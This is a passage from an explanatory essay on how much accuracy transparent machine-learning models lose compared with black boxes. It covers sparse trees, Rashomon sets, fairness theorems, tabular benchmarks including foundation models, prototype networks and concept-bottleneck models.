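| 0.005 | 32 | 3 or 4 |

The well-known three-rule list is therefore partly a result of the chosen penalty, $\lambda$. The data don't determine the right penalty. A judge who can easily follow a fourth rule has reason to want a low $\lambda$, and a clerk who must apply the rules from memory may want a high one. If the penalty is too high, the best model may contain no rules, as *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) points out.

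The penalty for each leaf also affects which groups of patients can get their own questions. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* proves that every question in the best tree must apply to at least a share $2\lambda$ of the training cases. Without the question, the tree would give all the cases at that point the same prediction, and predicting the more common outcome would be right for at least half of them. Asking more can therefore correct at most half of those cases, and it must correct at least a share $\lambda$ of all cases to justify an extra leaf. At $\lambda = 0.01$, no question can be reserved for fewer than 2% of patients. If 1% take a drug that is dangerous only for people with weak kidneys, then no matter how many of them die, the best tree will never include a question about kidneys just for those patients.

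### The price of interpretability

A hospital that doesn't want to commit to a fixed rate for trading accuracy against readability can compare all the available trade-offs. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas and colleagues plot the lowest achievable error at each level of readability. They observe that people take in a model one piece at a time, such as one weight of a linear model or one question of a decision tree. Their simplest measure of readability is the number of these steps, where fewer is better.

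In their example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight. Both inputs are on a standard scale, and their correlation is 0.9. The most accurate equation is

$$\text{age} = 2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight}$$

where age is measured from the average, and its mean squared error is 0.25. The best equation with height alone has an error of 0.42, and using neither input gives 2.04. So leaving out weight costs 0.17, and leaving out height as well costs another 1.62. Many people would accept the small loss for a shorter equation but not the large one.

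The minus sign before weight looks wrong, because heavier children are usually older. It makes sense only together with height, since of two equally tall children the heavier one tends to be younger. An explanation that starts with "−0.94 × weight" first presents a model with an error of 4.74, more than twice the error of using no inputs. Starting with "2.12 × height" gives an error of 1.13. Both explanations take two steps, so the number of steps doesn't show which one is better.

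Bertsimas and colleagues therefore propose a measure that includes the errors along the way. If $c_k$ is the error after step $k$, an explanation with $K$ steps gets the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c_k$$

and a lower score means a more readable model. A large $\gamma$ favours short explanations, while a small one favours explanations that are already accurate after the first steps. The choice can reverse a ranking. An analyst could build a second equation by choosing the best multiple of height, keeping it fixed, and only then adding weight, which gives roughly 1.27 × height − 0.18 × weight.

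| Equation | Error after height | Error after weight | Score, $\gamma = 1$ | Score, $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Built one step at a time | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the second equation is more readable, and choosing it raises the error by 0.14. At $\gamma = 10$, the most accurate equation is also the more readable of the two, so choosing the readable one doesn't raise the error. Two analysts with the same data could report different losses in accuracy because they disagree about what makes a model easy to read. The mathematics doesn't determine which $\gamma$ fits doctors or judges. A curve based on training errors also misses any gain from reduced overfitting, because enlarging the set of models never raises the lowest training error.

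### Breiman's dilemma

The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes him as giving decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Breiman thought simple models of medical or financial data usually lose accuracy because complex processes produce such data.

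Rudin replies that Breiman's idea of simple models was too narrow, since he was mainly thinking of linear models and the trees built by CART, the 1984 algorithm he helped to develop. A linear model of rearrest changes the risk score by the same amount for every year of age, but the real risk falls and then levels off, a pattern that a GAM can follow. CART picks a tree's questions one at a time and never searches for the best whole tree. Breiman blamed trees in general for CART's errors, although 1984 computers could hardly have done better. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, he allowed too few readable models and searched them badly.

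Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, made a similar objection at the time. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. His "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman called this an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. Only comparisons on many datasets can settle that dispute. But a scorecard with about 30 inputs is much harder to take in than a three-rule list, and part of Rudin's disagreement with Breiman is about how complex a model can be and still count as simple.

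### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Rudin's main answer builds on an idea from Breiman's own paper. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. He used it to criticize statisticians who treated one well-fitting model as a true picture of nature. Rudin argues from the same effect that if many models are good, some of them are probably simple.

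Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. For a tolerance $\theta$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \leq \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}$ the training error and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest one. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. In one of their examples there are 100,000 models, of which 1% are good, and 526 simple models drawn at random from the total. The chance that at least one simple model is good is about

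$$1 - 0.99^{526} \approx 99.5\%.$$

If only one model in 100,000 were good, the chance would be about 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody chooses simple models at random. The calculation approximates cases where simple models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones.

A more realistic theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions. First, every good complex model must have a simple model that makes nearly the same predictions. Second, a small change in predictions must cause only a small change in the measured loss. If the Rashomon set is also wide enough, a complex model well inside it has a similar simple model that is also in the set, and a wider set contains more such simple models. The conclusion can fail if the simple models are clustered far from the good ones. The second condition can fail when the loss is a plain count of errors, because moving a predicted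 risk from 49% to 51% may turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest comparing very different training methods instead. If several perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set of near-best models is often large for data about people. Whether a prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job, which the records can't show in advance. Such noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models fit more chance patterns in the training data. An analyst who sees this when testing them on held-out cases switches to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is close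 to the best.

The researchers tested parts of this account. As they randomly flipped more of the recorded outcomes in four datasets, cross-validation, which repeatedly tests models on held-out data, led them to select shallower trees. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more inputs. When they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from such experiments rather than from tight proofs.

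Noise also shrinks the gap between models directly. If chance flips a share $\rho$ of the outcomes, a model with error $e$ on the original outcomes has the error

$$e + \rho(1 - 2e)$$

on the flipped ones. With $\rho = 25\%$, a black box that was wrong about 5% of cases is now wrong about 27.5%, and a readable model that was wrong about 9% is wrong about 29.5%. The gap has fallen from four percentage points to two. If events that nobody could foresee flipped the outcomes, the readable model really does cost only two points. But if clerks wrote down the wrong diagnosis for a quarter of patients, the readable model still misjudges four more patients in every hundred, and the test shows only half of its cost. Semenova and colleagues mention clerical errors as one source of noise, so a near-tie on noisy records may flatter the simpler model.

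The argument for simpler models also depends on the amount of data. A high Rashomon ratio means that many simple models are nearly as accurate as the best simple model, which may still be less accurate than the best complex one. The analyst switches to a simpler class only because complex models overfit, and they overfit less as the training data grows.

Rudin accepts that her argument is weaker where outcomes are nearly free of noise, as in image labeling, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Neural networks dominate such tasks, and there may be far fewer good models to choose from. Dziugaite and colleagues add that when a black box can be almost perfectly accurate, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to the number of training cases rather than the square root of that number. In the earlier example, 100 times as much data would then cut the black box's six extra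 points to 0.06 rather than 0.6, so the readable model would lose its advantage sooner.

How noisy a problem is depends on the inputs as well as the outcome. Age and smoking habits leave great uncertainty about who will develop cancer in the next five years, while a biopsy image leaves much less uncertainty about who has it now. A hospital that adds scans or genetic tests to its records may therefore find that a readable model no longer matches a black box's accuracy.

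Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, think people can often resolve the conflict without a moral judgement. They count a trade-off as genuine only if nobody can fully achieve both goals together and the choice between them is hard. Once developers specify where and why they will use a model, they may find that one model achieves both goals or that one option clearly serves the purpose better. Rashomon-set theory gives reason to expect a model that achieves both when outcomes are noisy. But a hospital might want to detect tumours and let doctors check the model, when the best readable model misses more tumours. Stating these purposes doesn't determine how many more missed tumours readability is worth.

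### Equally good models with different reasons

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also makes the logic of any one model less informative. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared models that predict loan defaults from credit records supplied by FICO. Logistic regression classified 73.1% of applicants correctly, and a readable two-layer additive model classified 73.8% correctly. To see which inputs mattered, they shuffled one input at a time among the applicants and measured how much each model's loss rose. Shuffling the share of available credit in use raised the loss by 23% for logistic regression but did not change it for the additive model. The additive model relied more on recent credit inquiries, which mattered little in logistic regression.

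One bank could therefore tell an applicant that she uses too much of her credit limit, while another tells her that too many lenders have recently checked her record. Each explanation would be true of that bank's model. But they call for different remedies, and neither shows what would make her a safer borrower.

The models can also disagree about who should get the loan. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can give different answers for at most 10%. If each is wrong about 34% of people, roughly the error rate of the models for Broward County, they could differ on as many as 68%. The noise that helps simple models compete on accuracy therefore also leaves more room for an arbitrary choice among models.

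Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an advantage. One of their algorithms lists all the nearly optimal small trees for a dataset, and an interactive tool displays 1,365 of them for the COMPAS data. An expert can look for a tree in which more prior offences never lower the predicted risk, or one that treats two groups more equally, without losing much accuracy. Black boxes vary in the same way, but nobody can read them to compare how they reach their predictions.

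This is a good answer for whoever builds the model, but a weaker one for the person being judged. A bank could pick the tree whose reasons sound most respectable. A defendant could fairly ask why the court used a tree that keeps him in jail instead of an equally accurate one that would release him. The court's answer would be more convincing if it published how it chose the tree and had a judge look more closely at defendants for whom the best trees give different results.

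### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove a theorem that challenges the common argument that simple models are fairer because anyone can check them for bias. They consider a college, employer or lender that ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. Efficiency is the average quality of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from a disadvantaged group. A simple rule puts applicants with different records into the same category and gives them all the category's average score.

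Let $f(x)$ be the true quality of an applicant with record $x$, and let $\mu(x, A)$ and $\mu(x, D)$ be the shares of the population who have that record and belong to the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Group membership makes no difference to quality once the full record is known. Disadvantage means that better records are relatively more common in the advantaged group:

$$f(x) > f(x') \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{\mu(x, A)}{\mu(x, D)} > \frac{\mu(x', A)}{\mu(x', D)}.$$

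Under these conditions, and if no two categories have exactly equal averages, every simple rule can be improved. For each one, there is a more complex rule that does at least as well on both measures no matter how many people the college admits, and strictly better on both for at least one number of places.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate the problem with the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose the college has 100 places, and 500 advantaged and 500 disadvantaged students apply with records that are the same except for the essays. Of these students, 300 of the advantaged and 100 of the disadvantaged write strong essays. Students with strong essays have an 80% chance of graduating, and the others have a 40% chance.

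| Admission rule | Expected graduates | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 56 | 50 |
| Ignore essays and prefer advantaged students | 64 | 0 |
| Draw lots among students with strong essays | 80 | 25 |
| Admit disadvantaged students with strong essays first | 80 | 100 |

The last rule beats the lottery on both measures, as the theorem predicts. The proof works in a similar way, by moving high-quality disadvantaged applicants up or low-quality advantaged applicants down. The hard part is showing that a suitable move always exists.

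The second row illustrates another of their theorems. When the college ignores essays, advantaged students graduate more often, so a college that cares only about graduation has a reason to favour them. It would have no such reason if it read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

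Supporters of readable models point out that, in the example, reading the essays without considering group membership raises the number of graduates but cuts the number of disadvantaged students admitted from 50 to 25. The improvement on both measures comes from giving disadvantaged students priority, which the law may forbid if the groups are races. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups could instead reflect where people live or went to school, and that lawmakers should know what would be lost under a ban.

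The better rule is also easy to read, since it fits in one sentence. The college's mistake was to discard useful information. A neural network that never received the essays would have the same problem. The main theorem covers decision trees and models that leave out inputs. A more general version covers points scores that ignore group membership, as long as each total is assigned the true average for the people who have it. The theorem generally doesn't cover a GAM, because a GAM doesn't average people within categories. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that there are other ways to define simplicity and that interpretability is a broader idea.

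They also assume that the decision-maker can know the true quality of every type of applicant. A real lender has to estimate it from past customers, and may have only three with a particular combination of facts. Splitting them off into their own category could make predictions worse, for the reason Dziugaite and colleagues give. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognise that developers simplify models to avoid overfitting, but they count the lost equity as a further drawback. The theorem sets no minimum size for that loss. If the more complex rule would change one admission in ten thousand, a college could reasonably keep the rule that its applicants can follow.

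## The measured cost on tables of data

Only tests on real records can show how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model. For loans, medical risk and public policy, those records are mostly tables in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it, such as income or blood pressure.

### GAMs and established black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models on 20 public datasets, half with a yes-or-no outcome and half with a numerical one. Two of the other models, decision trees and linear or logistic regression, were also transparent. The five black boxes were random forests, the boosted ensembles XGBoost and CatBoost, and two neural networks. For a fair comparison, the researchers tried many settings for each model, such as the number of trees, which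 took 68,500 runs in total.

They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability on tables of data. This means that a GAM can sometimes match a black box, but 20 datasets are too few to show how often it falls short.

A review of earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) combines results from 143 papers and 430 datasets and finds no statistically significant average difference between GAMs and neural networks on any of three common measures, including the AUC. But neural networks were a fairly weak baseline, because boosted ensembles were for years the usual first choice for tables of data.

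A plain GAM, with one curve per input and no pairs of inputs, has more trouble matching the accuracy of boosted ensembles. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost beat a plain GAM on 12 of 14 datasets with a numerical outcome, but on only 5 of 10 with a yes-or-no outcome. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no prediction only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, while even small errors count against a numerical prediction. Bail and loan decisions usually rest on yes-or-no outcomes, for which the plain GAM compared better with XGBoost.

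### Tabular foundation models

Newer black boxes have raised the accuracy that transparent models have to match. One kind, the tabular foundation model, is a large neural network already trained on many datasets, often artificial ones. A hospital can give it a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with a new patient's record, and get a prediction without training its own model.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested one of these networks, TabICLv2, on four collections of datasets. They also tested CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM built from many small trees. The figures are average shares of correct predictions:

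| Collection | Datasets | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The EBM was at most two percentage points behind CatBoost, and slightly ahead of it on BeyondArena. It trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. At the TabArena-Lite error rates, the EBM would make 1,350 errors in 10,000 decisions, CatBoost 1,340 and TabICLv2 1,200. Claims that transparency barely reduces accuracy on tables therefore depend on which black box is used for comparison, and many were made before networks like TabICLv2 were available.

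Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows, far fewer than a large lender has. Boosted ensembles used to catch up with foundation models on larger datasets, but the industry analyst AIMultiple reports that they no longer do. On datasets with more than 10,000 rows and a mix of numbers and categories, the foundation models LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 had an average AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.876 for LightGBM, a boosted ensemble. A lender with a million customers therefore can't assume that a GAM that matches its boosted ensemble also matches the best model available.

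### What the averages hide

An average gap near zero can include large losses. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compares an additive model called CoGA²M with LightGBM on datasets with numerical outcomes. It measures accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. On 22 of the datasets, the additive model's average $R^2$ was about 0.01 higher than LightGBM's. On a set of sales figures, it scored 0.63 and LightGBM 0.52. But on data about the movement of a robot arm, it scored only 0.61, compared with 0.82 for LightGBM. The arm's position depends on several joints acting together, which a model that adds up the effects of single variables and pairs of variables can't fully express. A hospital whose patients' risks depend on such combinations could lose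 a lot of accuracy by using an additive model, even if the average loss across datasets is near zero.

The accuracy gap also depends on how accuracy is measured. When Eisenberg and colleagues predicted numerical outcomes on 119 datasets, the EBM's typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's. In Bell and colleagues' public-policy tests, black boxes had higher precision than transparent models among the top-ranked cases, but not higher overall accuracy.

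Rankings can make a small gap look large. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a leaderboard, puts the EBM about 160 Elo points below LightGBM. Elo is a rating system from chess that uses the difference between two ratings to predict how often one player beats the other. On the usual scale, a 160-point lead means LightGBM should win about 72% of comparisons. But it could win each of them by a tenth of a percentage point, which many hospitals would give up for a readable model. To choose between the two, a hospital needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on its own records.

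To measure that loss fairly, the hospital also has to find a good transparent model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine transparent methods for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, using 216 datasets in total. It included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model. For numerical outcomes, the ranking of methods was fairly stable. The EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, ranked highest, and properties of a dataset helped to predict which method would do well.

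For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no consistent ranking of the models, and the same properties were not useful for choosing one. A court that wants a transparent model to predict rearrest therefore has to try several, or it may overestimate how much accuracy it would lose.

Methods that explicitly search for small models, such as the optimal decision trees of GOSDT, took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The extra time is easy to justify for a score that a court will use for years, but harder for a model that a company retrains every night.

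*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for building a GAM led to different insights about the data.

### When an additive model is too large to read

CoGA²M did well in a much larger test, on the 300 datasets of the full TALENT collection. Against models that included boosted ensembles and recent neural networks, it ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. Dimitriadis and colleagues used the same settings for CoGA²M on every dataset, while many competitors had theirs tuned to each one, so its ranking may understate how well it can predict. They conclude that such models can compete "without sacrificing interpretability".

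That conclusion is doubtful for datasets with many columns, because CoGA²M includes a surface for every pair of inputs. With $d$ inputs there are

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which makes 45 for 10 inputs and 1,035 for the 46 inputs in the pneumonia records. Caruana and colleagues' GAM kept only 10 of those pairs, but CoGA²M would keep them all. Its training procedure pushes unneeded weights toward zero, but no separate step removes pairs. Dimitriadis and colleagues also report that a version without pairs was less accurate on the datasets they tried. A reader can plot every part of this model, but with more than a thousand plots it is transparent in name only. Its ranking is good evidence that additive models can be accurate, and much weaker evidence that models people can actually read are.

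Even a modest number of pairs makes a model harder to follow. The paper on locally additive models gives an example with bicycle rentals, where an EBM with pairs describes the effect of the hour with one curve and seven surfaces. A reader who wants to know how much 8 am adds to expected rentals on a working day won't find a single number, because each surface depends on both the hour and another input. To see whether rentals always fall during the evening, the reader would have to check the curve against every row of every surface.

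The paper instead proposes drawing several curves for one input, each of which applies under a simple condition. For example, at 8 am the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A plain GAM averages these effects into one curve and misses the commuting pattern. On the datasets where XGBoost beat the plain GAM, the new model closed a median of 37% of the gap for numerical outcomes and 31% for yes-or-no outcomes. It added only about eight curves to the GAM, while the EBM with pairs added 14 or 15 surfaces. But the EBM with pairs was clearly more accurate than the new model on 11 of the 24 datasets and clearly less accurate on only one.

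This design also shows how the price of accuracy rises. Its users can limit how many conditions select a curve:

| Most conditions per curve | Share of the gap to XGBoost closed | Interactions to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 49% | 9.6 |

In the medians for numerical outcomes, going from one condition to two adds 2.6 interactions and closes another 20% of the gap. A third condition adds 5.1 more interactions but closes only another 12%. A team could use such a table to decide how many conditions to allow, instead of choosing only between a plain GAM and a black box.

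### Cases unlike the training data

A black box that is more accurate than a transparent model on familiar cases may lose that advantage under distribution shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by creating artificial shifts in datasets with numerical inputs and outcomes. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset, trained the models only on the cases outside it, and tested them on the cases inside. With house prices, for example, a model might train on small and large houses and then be tested on medium-sized ones.

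A search program moved the region to wherever a simple model did worst after training on the remaining cases. For 28 datasets, the simple model predicted from the most similar training cases. For the other 12, it was a support vector machine, another standard method. The researchers kept the hardest splits for each dataset, which produced 40 shifted datasets, but their main comparison of CoGA²M with LightGBM covers only 22. They dropped the other 18 because both models failed on the new region, both still predicted almost perfectly, or neither had learned the original data well.

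On these 22 datasets, the additive model's $R^2$ fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.49. The additive model's $R^2$ fell less on 18 of the datasets. On one economic dataset, it fell from 0.995 to 0.904, while LightGBM's fell from 0.992 to −0.275. These results fit how the models work, since a smooth curve can continue a trend across a gap in the data, while a decision tree gives the same prediction until its next threshold.

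Two datasets supply more than 60% of the additive model's average advantage over LightGBM, and the median advantage is only 0.12. The largest advantage is on laptop prices, where both models scored below zero in the new region, and the researchers' own rule should have excluded that dataset. The rule did exclude two datasets on computer activity, where the additive model scored −111 and −232 and LightGBM scored about −6 and −5. Including them would turn the average in LightGBM's favor. Smooth curves seem to work better across most gaps, but they occasionally continue in a badly wrong direction. A hospital may worry more about a few absurd predictions than about a slightly larger typical error.

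The test also covers only one kind of shift, in which the new cases are unfamiliar but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. It doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes, real changes such as a new scanner, or the asthma problem, where sending patients home would have changed how dangerous asthma was. Because CoGA²M contains every pair of inputs, its advantage may not carry over to a GAM with a few readable curves.

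### Readable foundation models

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of foundation models while making part of the calculation visible. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, present KernelICL, which builds on TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2. TabICL turns each case into a list of 512 numbers, and its last layers convert the new case's list into a prediction. KernelICL replaces those last layers with a weighted average of past outcomes:

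$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past case $i$ had the outcome and 0 if not, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In one version, a past case gets more weight the closer its 512 numbers are to those of the new case. If customers who defaulted carry 70% of the weight, the predicted risk of default is 70%.

The researchers tested three versions on 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

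| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabICL, average of many runs | 83.33% |
| TabICL, single run | 83.05% |
| KernelICL, three versions | 82.79% to 82.88% |
| CatBoost | 81.47% |
| KernelICL with five past cases | 81.28% |

KernelICL loses about half a percentage point of accuracy and still beats CatBoost. But the 55 datasets are mixed, and nine of them concern exchange-rate movements, so the average is weak evidence of how KernelICL would perform on data about patients or defendants. Eisenberg and colleagues later compared one version of KernelICL with TabICLv2 on their four collections and found gaps of 0.5 to 4.6 points. These gaps are probably due in part to TabICLv2 being newer than the network KernelICL builds on.

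The weights are also hard to inspect. In the accurate versions, they are spread over the equivalent of about 12% to 29% of past cases. For a lender with 19,200 past customers, as in one of the datasets, checking one decision would mean looking at roughly 2,300 to 5,500 people. Users can restrict KernelICL to five past cases, which a loan officer could read in a few minutes. But its accuracy then drops below CatBoost's, removing the advantage that made a foundation model attractive.

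Seeing the five cases behind a prediction reveals only part of the calculation. Suppose four of the five customers most similar to Maria defaulted, and the model gives her an 80% risk. She can check the average in her head. But if she asks why the model considers her similar to those four, the bank can only cite distances between lists of 512 numbers, and nobody can say what any of those numbers means. KernelICL therefore fails Lipton's test of decomposability, and nobody could work out its predictions by hand from the original records.

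This hidden step accounts for much of the accuracy. A person can follow an ordinary nearest-neighbour model, which measures similarity directly from facts such as age and income, but Miftachov and colleagues found it about five percentage points less accurate than KernelICL when both used a similar share of past cases. On a diabetes dataset, KernelICL chose patients who resembled the new patient more closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors. That resemblance is reassuring, but the researchers had to discover it afterwards by comparing the neighbours, much as they would with a post-hoc explanation.

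The visible cases are still useful. A doctor who sees that a prediction rests on five patients, two of them with the wrong diagnosis on file, has found an error that a black box would not have revealed. KernelICL is best described as a black box with a readable last step, so its small loss of accuracy does not measure how much accuracy a fully transparent model would lose.

Eisenberg and colleagues' method, TICL³, shows the contribution of each input instead. It first fits one linear formula to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the network's hidden representation to find up to 400 similar past cases, then fits a correction to the first formula's errors on those cases. Adding the correction to the first formula gives a linear formula for that case alone. Across the four collections, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2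 on average, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the corrections for each case raised this to 89.9%. A bank could show Maria the formula it used for her, but she couldn't rely on it to plan, because if she paid off some debts, the network might select different past customers and produce a different formula. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an input with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction, because it may influence which cases the network selects.

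This problem is most severe in a faster variant, which blends formulas prepared in advance and is almost as accurate as the main version. In one test, every input had a weight of zero in the formula for the predicted class in 43.8% of the real cases. The prediction still varied from case to case because the hidden representation determined how the variant blended the constant terms. In such cases, the bank would be giving applicants a correct formula that contained no reasons for its decision.

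## The measured cost in image and language models

Transparent models should lose the most accuracy on photographs and text. A single pixel means little, so a GAM with one curve per pixel would be useless. Labels such as "chair" also contain little of the noise that helps simple models match complex ones on medical and court records. Researchers have therefore mostly tried to make part of a neural network readable rather than replace the whole network. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, say that black-box networks typically do best on images, and that building a truly readable model with comparable accuracy remains an unsolved problem.

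### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of the pictures it was trained on. It might label a bird a cardinal because the bird's head looks like a cardinal's head in one training picture and its beak looks like a cardinal's beak in another.

In ProtoPNet, the network that made this approach popular, an ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each region. ProtoPNet then compares every region with each prototype, which is a list of the same length. If $d^2$ is the squared distance between the two lists, their similarity is

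$$\log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match scores 9.2, and a region at a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps the score of the best-matching region. It then multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

*This looks like what?* (2025) divides the training into three steps. The program first adjusts the image network and the prototypes while the final weights, which turn similarity scores into totals, stay fixed. Next, it moves each prototype to a matching region of a real training image, which gives the reader a picture of the prototype. Finally, it adjusts the final weights.

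ProtoPNet, like KernelICL, is a black box with a readable last step. A reader can check the final sum and look at the matching pictures, but can't follow how the image network produced the lists of numbers. Two regions that look alike to a person may be far apart in these numbers, and regions that look different may be close. Schlinge and colleagues cite research in which such networks handled compression artefacts poorly. These are the faint marks left by saving a photograph as a smaller file.

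*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists the accuracy of several prototype networks on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It also lists their purity, which measures how consistently a prototype picks out the same part of a bird, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
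| ProtoPShare | 74.7% | 0.43 |

These figures show how much the accuracy lost to transparency would depend on the model's design. Compared with a hypothetical black box that is right 88% of the time, ProtoPool would be 2.5 percentage points less accurate and ProtoPShare 13.3 points less accurate. Measuring the actual loss would require a comparison with an unrestricted network trained on the same photographs.

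The two most accurate networks also have the least consistent prototypes, so a small accuracy gap is not evidence that the explanations make sense. ProtoPNet has other problems. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) found that its prototypes mostly match the same part of the object, and ProtoPNet's developers noticed that some prototypes matched the background instead of the bird.

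Developers can fix some of these faults without losing accuracy. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a prototype that did not distinguish a bird's head from its wing, and a method that split that prototype in two. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

### Concept-bottleneck models

A concept-bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

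$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\phi$ is a neural network, $c$ holds the concept values, and $\psi$ is usually a weighted sum that gives the prediction $y$. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the outcome, and training penalises errors in both.

Suppose a model scores arthritis in knee x-rays as 2 times "bone spurs" plus 3 times "narrow joint". For one patient, the model estimates these concepts at 0.9 and 0.2, so the score is 2.4. A doctor who can see that the joint is clearly narrow changes the 0.2 to 1, and the score rises to 4.8. A doctor can't correct a prototype network this way, because its prototypes have no names.

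The correction works only if the value for "bone spurs" contains only information about bone spurs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that networks often put other information into their concept values because it makes the final prediction more accurate, an effect called concept leakage. For example, the network might give "bone spurs" a value of 0.91 in mild cases and 0.97 in severe ones, even when the spurs look the same. The final sum can use that difference, but the doctor reads both values as "yes".

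One sign of leakage is accuracy that is too good. If two bird species share every concept on the list, a model that uses only those concepts has to guess between them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore measures leakage as

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy possible from the true concepts},\; 0).$$

If the true concepts allow 85% accuracy at best and the model reaches 88%, its leakage score is three percentage points. A score of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model can leak information and still fall short of the best accuracy the true concepts allow. Checking that the model recognises its concepts doesn't rule out leakage either, because even accurate concepts can leak, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

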